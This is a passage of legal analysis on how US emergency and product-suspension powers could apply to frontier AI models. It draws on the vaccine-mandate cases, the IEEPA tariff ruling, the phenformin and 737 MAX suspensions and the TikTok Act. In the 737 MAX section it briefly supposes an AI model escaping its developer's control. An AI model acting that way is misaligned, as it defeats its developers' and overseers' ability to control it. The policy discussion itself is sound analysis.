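The first rule came from OSHA, the workplace safety agency in the benzene case. It required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that each worker was either vaccinated against COVID-19 or took a weekly test and wore a mask. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA issued it under a power to set emergency standards without the usual public consultation. To use that power, the agency must find that workers face a "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA estimated that the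 rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, which was far better evidence of harm than it had about benzene at 10 parts per million.

The Court blocked the rule by six votes to three in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority reasoned that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, and that COVID-19 was not one in most jobs because people could also catch it at home, at school or at a sports event. The majority would have let OSHA protect scientists who handled the virus or employees in unusually cramped workplaces, but the rule made almost no distinction between jobs. The majority added that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in half a century.

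Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan replied in a joint dissent that OSHA had long regulated fire and faulty wiring, which also kill people at home. This is a good answer to the claim that a hazard must be specific to the workplace. The majority had a better point about the remedy, because a vaccination, unlike wearing a hard hat, cannot be undone at the end of a shift. That point is still a little unfair to OSHA, since the rule let employers offer tests and masks instead.

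The second rule came from the Department of Health and Human Services. Hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that took money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes, had to ensure that their staff, about 10 million people, were vaccinated. The rule allowed medical and religious exemptions but did not let staff test instead. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect. Kavanaugh and Chief Justice John Roberts joined the three justices who had dissented in the OSHA case.

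Health and Human Services may attach conditions to its funding that it finds necessary for patients' health and safety. Neither that statute nor OSHA's mentions vaccines. But an infected nurse can infect patients, who are often old or already ill, and the department had for decades required facilities to control infections. Many states already required health workers to get other vaccinations. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the federal government had not traditionally imposed such requirements, but the majority treated the new requirement as a version of a familiar one.

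The Health and Human Services rule survived and OSHA's did not, even though OSHA's gave workers an alternative to vaccination. Breadth was part of the reason, since OSHA's rule covered about eight times as many people, but the Health and Human Services rule still covered 10 million. The connection between the danger and the agency's job probably mattered more. Health and Human Services was protecting patients in places it paid to treat them, while OSHA was using the workplace as a convenient way to reach most of the adult population.

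The health rule was also a condition for receiving federal money rather than a direct command. A hospital could in theory refuse Medicare patients, though few could afford to. A health agency could therefore more easily restrict the AI models that hospitals use on patients than turn its hospital rules into a general safety regime for developers.

### The tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is broader than any of these health statutes. Before using it, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency. He may then act on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Act combines nine verbs, including "investigate", "block", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of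 dealing, such as use, transfer, importation and exportation, for what Kagan calculated as 99 possible actions.

She did so in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared one emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and another over "large and persistent" trade deficits. He put duties of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 per cent on most Chinese imports under the drug emergency, and a duty of at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner under the trade emergency. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total duty on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Seven small businesses and twelve states challenged the tariffs in two lawsuits.

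On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government's case depended on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. Roberts, writing for all six on this point, noted that many federal laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which this included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax, and none of the verbs listed alongside "regulate" concerns raising revenue. The majority had used much the same method on the CDC's statute, where it read a general word narrowly because of the words around it.

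The six disagreed about whether an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that when Congress did let presidents set tariffs, it usually capped the rate, limited the duration or required an investigation first. The government had also said that trade deals worth $15 trillion could depend on the tariffs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary reading was enough. Jackson would also have consulted the committee reports behind the Act, which describe a power to freeze or control foreign property.

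Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented. President Nixon had put a 10 per cent tariff on most imports in 1971. When importers sued, his lawyers defended it under an earlier statute with the same wording as IEEPA, and a court upheld it. In 1976 the Supreme Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports". Kavanaugh argued that anyone paying attention in 1977 would have understood IEEPA's wording to include tariffs. All the justices accepted that a president could use IEEPA to block imports, and Kavanaugh thought it odd that he could therefore stop every shipment from China but not charge even one dollar on any of them.

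Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from an embargo because it takes money from Americans for the Treasury, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The result is strange as trade policy, but the reason for it is sound, because a president who can raise his own revenue has less need of Congress. The ruling also means that officials cannot assume a power to ban something includes every milder measure. IEEPA does let the president act through licences, so he could prohibit a transaction and then permit it on conditions, such as a security audit. That would probably be safer in court than claiming a separate power to order audits.

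The justices did not decide whether the threats were "unusual and extraordinary". The challengers had argued that the tariffs did not deal with such a threat, and a trade deficit that officials themselves call persistent seems ordinary. The government maintained that courts could not review the president's declaration at all. As Roberts observed, Congress can end an emergency over the president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto. A president who wanted to declare an emergency over frontier AI could therefore expect little trouble over the finding itself, but would have more difficulty showing that the statute authorised the measure.

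### Foreign threats and informational materials

IEEPA suits AI measures aimed at foreign access much better than those aimed at domestic sales. President Biden's 2023 AI order used it, relying on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large, potentially dangerous models. The threat came from abroad and the customers were foreign, so the connection to the emergency was fairly direct. A president would have a much weaker basis for using IEEPA against an American company selling an American model to Americans. Ball and Frazier were probably right that IEEPA would not support vetting models before release, but that conclusion would not extend to controls on foreign access.

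IEEPA also has an exception that could matter a great deal to AI developers. A president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, such as books, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds, whatever their format. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. A separate exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

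Two federal judges applied the exception in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, a video app with a Chinese owner. Government lawyers argued that they were only stopping business transactions, such as hosting the app or offering it for download. The judges replied that users could not exchange videos without those transactions, so the ban restricted the exchange "indirectly", which the exception also covered. They blocked the restrictions, and President Biden withdrew the underlying order in 2021 before any appeals court decided the question.

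By the same reasoning, an essay or a translation that a chatbot sends to a user in France looks like informational material, and an IEEPA order cutting off French users would at least indirectly stop its export. Model weights are a harder case because they are a file of numbers that a computer runs, which makes them more like software than a film, although developers could point out that people also publish and study them. The exception doesn't cover exports that the government separately controls on certain national-security grounds, so officials could try to use export-control law to stop it from protecting weights.

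### The case for reading emergency powers broadly

Defenders of broad emergency powers argue that Congress writes these statutes in general terms on purpose, because legislators in 1944 or 1977 could not list the measures a future crisis would require. If courts insist on specific words, the government will have powers suited only to emergencies that somebody has already imagined. The history Kavanaugh recounts supports this argument. After Watergate and Vietnam, Congress spent years cutting back presidential power and studied emergency authority closely. It tightened the procedures but kept the words "regulate" and "importation".

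Kavanaugh thought the argument was even stronger in foreign affairs, where a president has to bargain and adjust. In August 2025, for instance, Trump imposed a tariff on India for importing Russian oil, and he reduced it the following February after India, by the government's account, promised to stop. He also had precedents. In 2004 the Court let the military detain an American who had fought with the Taliban, under a law that authorised force but did not mention detention. In 1981 it let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, even though it found no specific authorisation in IEEPA.

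US courts have mostly rejected the argument that a new crisis calls for new powers. COVID-19 was as real an emergency as the country had faced in decades, and the CDC's and OSHA's statutes were both broadly worded, yet both agencies lost. Health and Human Services won because its rule resembled things it had done before, which is nearly the opposite argument. In the tariff case, Roberts rejected any special treatment for emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He added that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA were still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind later courts, but it repeats what a majority had decided in the 2023 student loan case.

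The foreign-affairs half of the argument is stronger. Roberts refused to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine "when it comes to tariffs", and the government had conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine might have less force where the president and Congress both hold power, as they do over the military. By Kavanaugh's count, six justices would not apply it to foreign affairs: the three dissenters, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who do not accept it anywhere. He is right about the doctrine, but the six are unlikely to vote together, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson had just ruled against the president without using it. Government lawyers defending an order to keep model weights from a hostile state might escape the doctrine, but they would still need a statute whose words cover the order.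 They would find it much harder to use the same foreign threat to justify stopping a company from serving customers within the United States.

None of this makes the next case easy to predict. Kavanaugh, Gorsuch and Barrett have described broadly the same four signs for judging whether a general statute clearly authorises a major measure:

- whether officials have found a new power in an old statute that nobody would have seen in it at the time;
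- how earlier administrations interpreted the statute;
- whether the measure fits the official's usual work;
- whether the wording is oblique or cryptic.

Kavanaugh thought all four signs favoured the president in the tariff case, while Gorsuch thought three went against him. Gorsuch also teased Kagan's group for reading IEEPA narrowly after reading health and climate statutes generously. He could have made a similar point about Kavanaugh, who read OSHA's powers narrowly and the president's generously. Only Roberts was in the majority in all four cases. The first sign would count against a broad AI order under a statute from 1950 or 1977, though Kavanaugh would reply that Congress did not write emergency powers to expire from lack of use.

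A government that eventually loses in court may still get most of what it wanted. The CDC's eviction moratorium lasted almost a year. Trial courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the lower courts paused their own decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled almost nine months later. Kavanaugh warned that refunding the billions of dollars involved was likely to be a "mess", and said a president could probably impose most of the same tariffs again under other statutes. Importers can at least hope for refunds, but if a developer had to keep a model offline for nine months before winning, its rivals would have released better ones by then.

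## Suspending one product after phenformin deaths and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The CDC had to argue that "other measures" included a ban on evictions. Officials who want to stop a dangerous drug or aircraft rarely need such an argument, because Congress has given them power to act at once and hear objections later. They used such powers against phenformin, a diabetes drug, in 1977 and against the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Each order relied on evidence about one product, although that evidence was less certain than one might expect. Bills now before Congress would create a comparable power over AI models.

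### Phenformin

Phenformin, sold in the United States from 1959, lowered blood sugar in adults whose diabetes did not require insulin. In some patients it caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. The FDA started formal withdrawal proceedings the following May, but expected them to last another six to twelve months.

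A 1962 amendment to the drug laws offered a faster route. It let the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare suspend a drug's approval immediately if he found "an imminent hazard to the public health". He had to give the manufacturer prompt notice and the chance of an expedited hearing, and he could not delegate the decision. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned Secretary Joseph Califano to suspend phenformin under this power, which no secretary had ever used. The FDA held a public hearing in May, and Califano suspended the drug's approval on 25 July.

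Califano's main evidence was a set of estimates by the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, described in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). The bureau estimated 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis a year for every 1,000 phenformin users, a sixteenfold range. With half of the cases fatal, that meant 0.125 to 2 deaths a year per 1,000 users, or 5 to 80 times the rate for other widely used drugs known to cause deaths. The total was 4 to 60 deaths a month, which implies about 370,000 users. Califano also noted that sales had stopped in Norway and Canada after similar cases, and that several American hospital clinics had stopped using the drug.

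He weighed five factors:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary proceedings continued;
- how likely that harm was;
- the risk to current patients of losing the drug suddenly, given the other treatments available;
- whether the ordinary proceedings would probably end in withdrawal anyway;
- whether anything else would protect the public.

The fourth factor is a useful safeguard because it discourages officials from using an emergency power in a case they expect to lose later. On the fifth factor, the manufacturers replied that they had strengthened the drug's label in January, but Califano concluded that new labels would not reduce the drug's use quickly enough.

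Because of the third factor, he allowed general sales to continue for 90 days so that patients could change treatment. He also arranged a limited supply for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. By the bureau's own figures, 90 more days at the same level of use would cause between 12 and 180 deaths, which seems a lot to accept in an emergency. But changing treatment was risky too. Robinson and Leonard (1978), in *Adverse Reactions in Changing From Phenformin Therapy*, reported two major reactions in patients who had switched to another diabetes drug, including an 83-year-old man who came to the emergency room four days later.

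Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug available. They argued that an "imminent hazard" meant a crisis, which could hardly exist when much of the data was old. A 1962 Senate report gave them some support, since it reserved the power for "the exceptional case of an emergency". Judge Corcoran rejected the argument in October 1977. Borrowing a test from pesticide cases, he held that officials needed only a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" before the ordinary proceedings could finish. A drug that had been killing people at a steady rate for years could therefore be an imminent hazard. Corcoran accepted the use of old data because, by the FDA's account, the agency had worked out the size of the risk only after re-evaluating the data that spring.

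Corcoran reviewed the suspension under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, so it didn't matter that respectable scientists disagreed about phenformin. Califano also didn't have to show that phenformin was worse than every other drug still on sale. Corcoran refused to block the suspension, but he also refused the government's request for judgment without a trial, because the two sides disagreed about material facts. He noted that the suspension would arguably be arbitrary if the plaintiffs later proved that the bureau's estimates had no foundation.

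The plaintiffs also complained that a power to suspend a drug "immediately" did not include a 90-day delay or a special supply scheme. Corcoran thought the power to suspend implied both. His view can be reconciled with the tariff ruling, in which the Supreme Court refused to infer a power to tax imports from a power to block them. A delayed or partial suspension is a milder form of the same measure, while a tariff is a different measure. By this reasoning, a power to suspend an AI model would probably let officials suspend it for only some users, but it would not clearly let them order the developer to retrain it.

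The FDA permanently ended phenformin's approval in November 1978. Later research puts the risk towards the bottom of the bureau's range. *Epidemiology of lactic acidosis in type 2 diabetes patients with metformin*, a paper on a related drug, cites a rate for phenformin of 40 to 64 cases of lactic acidosis per 100,000 patient-years. If half of those cases were fatal, about 6 to 10 of 370,000 users would have died each month. *The Mechanism of Action of Biguanides* suggests that much of the excess risk came from treating patients whose kidneys or genes made them slow to clear the drug. This makes the manufacturers' case for better labels stronger than Califano allowed, although labels only work if doctors follow them. He was probably still right to suspend the drug, since other treatments existed.

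Deaths do not oblige a secretary to use the power. In the 1980s the Health Research Group filed a similar petition about two anti-inflammatory drugs that it linked to fatal blood disorders. Secretary Margaret Heckler refused it and asked for new labels instead, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. The FDA warned that it might reconsider if doctors kept prescribing the drugs for inappropriate purposes.

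### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. According to Business Jet Traveler, the FAA warned that a faulty sensor could cause the aircraft's flight-control system, MCAS, to force it into a dive. Airlines kept flying the planes. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

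Dozens of other regulators, including those of Canada and the European Union, grounded the aircraft while the FAA kept reaffirming its safety, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). On 12 March the acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding. Crashes have many possible causes, and the FAA wanted evidence connecting the two crashes. The FAA's testimony to Congress that May, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), described "fact-based, data-driven decision making" as the agency's guiding principle after the crashes.

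On 13 March, investigators learned from the Ethiopian wreckage how the aircraft had been configured just after take-off, and refined satellite data on its flight path became available. The grounding order the FAA issued that day, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), found that this information together indicated "some similarities" between the crashes and that a possible shared cause needed investigation. The FAA did not identify the cause or find that the design was defective.

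The other regulators seem to have had the better policy. A few days' grounding costs airlines money, but another crash could have killed more than 150 people, and two similar accidents to a new aircraft within five months were already a reason for caution. No third plane crashed during the FAA's three-day delay, but the agency could not have known that in advance. The delay did give the FAA a stronger record to defend, and under aviation law its findings of fact are conclusive in court if substantial evidence supports them.

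The order relied on a statute that lets the FAA's administrator issue immediately effective orders when an emergency "related to safety in air commerce" requires them. It doesn't mention grounding a model of aircraft, so it is less specific than the power over drug approvals. But deciding which aircraft may fly is the FAA's ordinary work, and the agency didn't need a surprising interpretation of the statute. Boeing said it had recommended the grounding itself, even though it still had "full confidence" in the plane. Boeing's support made a serious legal challenge unlikely.

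The grounding covered two versions of the 737 MAX. American airlines could not fly them anywhere, and nobody could fly them in US territory. Planes already in the air could finish their journeys. The FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, testing and repairs, and could issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes. An order suspending an AI model would need similar exceptions, because the developer would find it hard to repair the model without running it. But if officials feared that the model would escape its developer's control, running it internally might be the most dangerous use.

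The order remained in force for twenty months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted it in November 2020. Before returning aircraft to service, operators had to carry out maintenance, put their pilots through new training and make the corrections set out in a new safety directive, which included new flight-control software.

### Acting before a hearing

Due process ordinarily requires a hearing for an order against one company, but in an emergency the hearing can sometimes come after the order. The leading case is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). A 1977 law required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a surface coal mine immediately if an inspection showed that it was breaking the rules and creating an immediate danger to the public, or significant and imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind disasters such as the 1972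 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, when a coal-waste dam collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

A trial judge held that the law gave inspectors too much discretion. Inspectors had issued three stop orders against one company that officials later overturned on appeal, and the company had lost a lot of money. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with the judge. It held that the government may act before a hearing when it has to move quickly to protect public health and safety, so long as the law sets reasonably specific criteria and the company gets a prompt hearing afterwards. One of the criteria was whether a rational person would willingly remain exposed to the danger for as long as it took to fix. The justices thought this more specific than the "emergency" standard in aviation law, which an appeals court had already upheld.

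The Court also reasoned that mistakes happen in any programme, and that the successful appeals against the three mistaken orders showed that the review procedure worked. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days. A stop order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. But the Court left open whether a pattern of abuse would change the result. It relied on an older case that allowed hearings to come later "where only property rights are concerned", and an AI developer might argue that an order against its model also restricts speech.

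The drug, aviation and mining laws have much in common:

| | Phenformin | 737 MAX | Surface mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Suspend a drug's approval for an imminent hazard | Issue immediate orders in an air-safety emergency | Stop all or part of a mine |
| Evidence | Estimated death rate for one drug | Similarities between two crashes of one aircraft | An inspection of one mine |
| Scope | General sales, after 90 days | Two versions, with exceptions for tests and repairs | The dangerous operation |
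| Later review | Expedited hearing for the manufacturer, then the courts | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Decision on temporary relief within five days, then hearings and the courts |
| Conditions for return | None met; approval ended in 1978 | Corrections, maintenance and pilot training | Fixing the violation |

The orders differ most in what must happen before they are lifted. A mine owner knows from the start which violation to fix, whereas the FAA said only that it would lift the 737 MAX order when the emergency no longer required it. A general finding about diabetes drugs or jet aircraft would not have been enough to support the phenformin order or the 737 MAX order, and Califano and the FAA could not have told from it which product to stop.

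### Acting before anyone has died

Phenformin and the 737 MAX had both killed people before officials acted. With the worst AI risks, it may be too dangerous to wait for deaths, let alone for a second catastrophe to compare with the first, because the first could kill far more people than a plane crash.

The law does not always require deaths before regulators can act, however. The FDA's definition of an imminent hazard, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* (1977), lets officials declare one at any point in the chain of events that may lead to harm, before the final injury occurs. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires that killed nobody. In 1976 the FDA ended its provisional approval of the dye Red No. 2 after Soviet studies found that it caused cancer in rodents and a flawed FDA study could not prove it safe. The Environmental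 Law Reporter's *Certified Color Mfrs. Ass'n v. Mathews* explains that a court upheld the decision, but under a broader statute that let the agency act whenever "necessary to protect the public health".

The break-in at Hugging Face is probably the closest AI equivalent of the battery fires, because particular systems actually failed and nobody was killed. Laboratory tests of a dangerous capability are more like the rodent studies, but toxicologists have long experience of estimating human risks from animal studies, and tests of AI models do not yet predict real-world behaviour nearly as well.

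Drugs and aircraft also need government approval before anyone can sell or fly them. Their makers must supply evidence of safety to get that approval, and a suspension withdraws it. American law has no general approval system for AI models, so officials would often have to gather the evidence themselves or rely on whatever tests the developer chose to run.

Corcoran's test would be hard to meet for a rare catastrophe. In the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of 50,000 deaths, if ordinary proceedings against the model responsible took six months, the chance of disaster in that time would be about 1 in 20,000. Few judges would call that a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm. Yet the expected number of deaths would be 2.5, and the risk might be well worth removing if a suspension did little harm. California's legislators would face the same difficulty with the word "imminent"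 in the proposed shutdown power. They could tell officials to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity, as Judge Wright did for leaded petrol, but they would then have to decide how small a probability could justify switching off a model.

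## The TikTok law and constitutional limits on singling out one company

Califano and the FAA each singled out one product under laws that named no product, but Congress can also name the target itself. In April 2024 it passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. The Act required ByteDance to give up control of the app's American operations or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it. An AI developer that received an order of its own would probably object to being singled out and argue that its model produces speech. The TikTok rulings are the best guide to how judges would respond.

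### How the Act works

Congress legislated because earlier attempts had failed. Judges blocked the 2020 IEEPA ban, which began with a general finding that the spread of apps owned by Chinese companies threatened national security and then turned to TikTok's own data collection. President Trump also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and ByteDance challenged the order. The Biden administration then negotiated with the company over safeguards for two years, but concluded that any deal would depend on trusting ByteDance. The U.S. House committee behind the 2024 bill wrote in *House Report 118-417* that existing law did not deal with foreign adversaries' control of apps, although the United States had restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than a century.

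The Act does not forbid anyone to use TikTok. It forbids companies in the United States, such as app stores and hosting firms, to help distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application", on pain of large fines. An app can fall into that category in either of two ways:

- Congress put every app that ByteDance or TikTok operates into it directly. The prohibition took effect 270 days after the Act became law, on 19 January 2025.
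- The president can add another company's app if a foreign adversary controls the company, the app lets users share content and it has more than a million active users a month. He must publish a notice and a report to Congress, and determine that this app is a significant threat to national security. The 270 days run from the designation.

An app can escape the prohibition at any time through a "qualified divestiture". The president must determine that the sale ends the adversary's control and rules out any continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. He could extend TikTok's deadline once, by up to 90 days.

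Congress required a judgment about the particular app even for companies it did not name, so a general finding about Chinese technology would not be enough.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The justices heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the deadline, with no dissents.

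Much depended on how strictly the Supreme Court would examine the Act. Under *strict scrutiny*, which generally applies to laws that target speech for its content, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In its unsigned opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the Act was about who controlled TikTok, and TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos.

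The government defended the Act on two grounds, that China could collect sensitive data on Americans and that it could secretly manipulate what they watched. The second comes much closer to regulating content. The justices avoided ruling on that justification by concluding that Congress would have passed the Act because of the data concern alone.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to spy. The justices replied that Congress may act on predictions without complete evidence, and that Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence even if China had never used TikTok in this way. Chinese law required ByteDance to assist with intelligence work, and China had spent years gathering data on Americans. This is a lenient standard for a measure that could close a platform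 with 170 million American users.

That number made the burden on speech obvious, but it also made the data more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Many companies collect data, but the justices thought Congress could treat TikTok differently because of the combination of its scale, its exposure to a foreign adversary and the sensitivity of what it collected. They did not suggest that scale alone would have been enough. They also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of the ruling and warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

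Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the First Amendment plainly applied. Justice Neil Gorsuch had serious doubts that the Act was neutral about content, but he found the government's interest in protecting Americans' data compelling. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen. An AI developer might also be unable to see the evidence against it if officials relied on secret tests of its model.

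### Bills of attainder and equal protection

The US Constitution forbids *bills of attainder*, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. English parliaments used them to condemn people to death. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected the claim that the Act was a bill of attainder, and the Supreme Court did not consider the claim when it ruled a month later. The D.C. Circuit judges assumed that the ban protects corporations as well as people. Since the Act named its target, they only had to decide whether it imposed a punishment, and they used three tests to do so.

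Under the historical test, courts consider whether a burden resembles traditional punishments, such as confiscating property or barring someone from a profession. The judges thought the Act was more like an ordinary restriction on a company's lines of business, because ByteDance could sell TikTok instead of losing it, and TikTok could return whenever a sale went through. Under the functional test, courts consider whether the burden is so disproportionate that the stated purpose cannot be the real one. The judges saw the Act as a conventional attempt to remove a security risk. The motivational test requires unmistakable evidence that Congress meant to punish, and the judges found nothing close to that.

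Steilen (2024), a law professor, argued in a brief that the Act's consequences were of a kind historically treated as punishment. His argument is stronger if a sale was never realistic, and China had restricted the export of TikTok's algorithm to prevent one. When the judges discussed a related claim about TikTok's property, they blamed China for the difficulty of selling. They could not blame a foreign government if Congress gave an American company a condition it could not meet.

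TikTok also argued that Congress had treated it worse than similar companies. The judges accepted that a law burdening a single publisher needs more than a minimally rational justification, but they held that the security risks specific to TikTok were enough. They added that TikTok had received more individual attention, through years of negotiation, than the Act guarantees to companies the president designates later. Congress did not have to write findings or compile the kind of record courts expect from an agency.

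### After the ruling

TikTok went offline in the United States in January 2025 but soon returned (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). Trump chose not to enforce the Act. On 22 January 2026 ByteDance announced a joint venture in which it keeps 19.9 per cent and American and other investors hold the rest (Korea JoongAng Daily, *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban*, 2026). The venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. ByteDance was reportedly going to keep control of e-commerce and advertising, so the separation is less complete than the Act's wording might suggest. But the Act lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had said this one did. In August 2026 his administration also lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices (Sunil, *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*, 2026).

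The Act limited how long the president could postpone the ban, and the deal closed nine months after that limit. Although Congress had named the company, the measure and the deadline, the president still decided when to settle the matter.

### What carries over to an American AI developer

Some of the reasoning in the TikTok case would also help the government against an American company. Congress may name a company if it has reasons specific to that company, and it need not deal with every similar company at once. Courts can also defer to Congress's predictions when no foreign adversary is involved, since the justices based that deference on a case about American cable television. But that deference applies to Congress, so an official who orders one developer to withdraw a model would have to rely more on the respect that courts give the executive on national security, which is weaker when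 both the company and its customers are American.

The TikTok law differs substantially from a law aimed at an American AI developer. ByteDance had no First Amendment rights for its conduct abroad, but a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has them for what it does in the United States. The D.C. Circuit defended the Act as a way to end Chinese control of a platform, and added that American officials could not constitutionally take similar control of such a company. TikTok could also avoid a ban by shedding its foreign owner, which an American developer doesn't have. If Congress passed a law suspending a named model, it would need to offer another way out, such as restoring the model once its safeguards passed a test. Otherwise the law would look much more like a punishment.

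A letter from the Commerce Department could not be a bill of attainder, because the ban on such bills applies to legislatures. The developer would have to argue that the department lacked statutory authority, denied it due process or singled it out unfairly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 singled out Anthropic unfairly, since other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. Under the TikTok ruling, that complaint would depend on whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than the others, which general warnings about frontier AI could not establish.

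### Computer code as speech

EFF also invoked the slogan "code is speech", which comes from its campaign against export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion over publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a suit by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding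 whether the export rules were lawful.

Appeals judges recognised that source code can be speech, but they did not bar the government from regulating software. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code was speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

A Third Circuit ruling of 12 February 2026 is less favourable to developers. Defense Distributed publishes files for printing a plastic pistol with no serial number, and New Jersey had made it a crime to send such files to unlicensed people in the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because it had not explained what its files expressed. In April the court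 refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to settle when the First Amendment covers code, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

Model weights are probably closer to the pistol files than to Bernstein's program. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Someone who publishes weights for other researchers to study can reasonably dispute this, but a company that keeps its weights secret has a much weaker case because it isn't communicating them to anybody.

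### Model outputs as speech

Such a company would do better to rely on what its models write. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi quotes Dean Ball calling on lawyers to move beyond "code is speech" and pointing out that the technology is a large *language* model.

The first court asked to decide whether a language model's output is protected speech declined to do so. The mother of a Florida teenager sued Character Technologies after her son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal, but the case settled, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Other courts will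 probably have to decide the question before long. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

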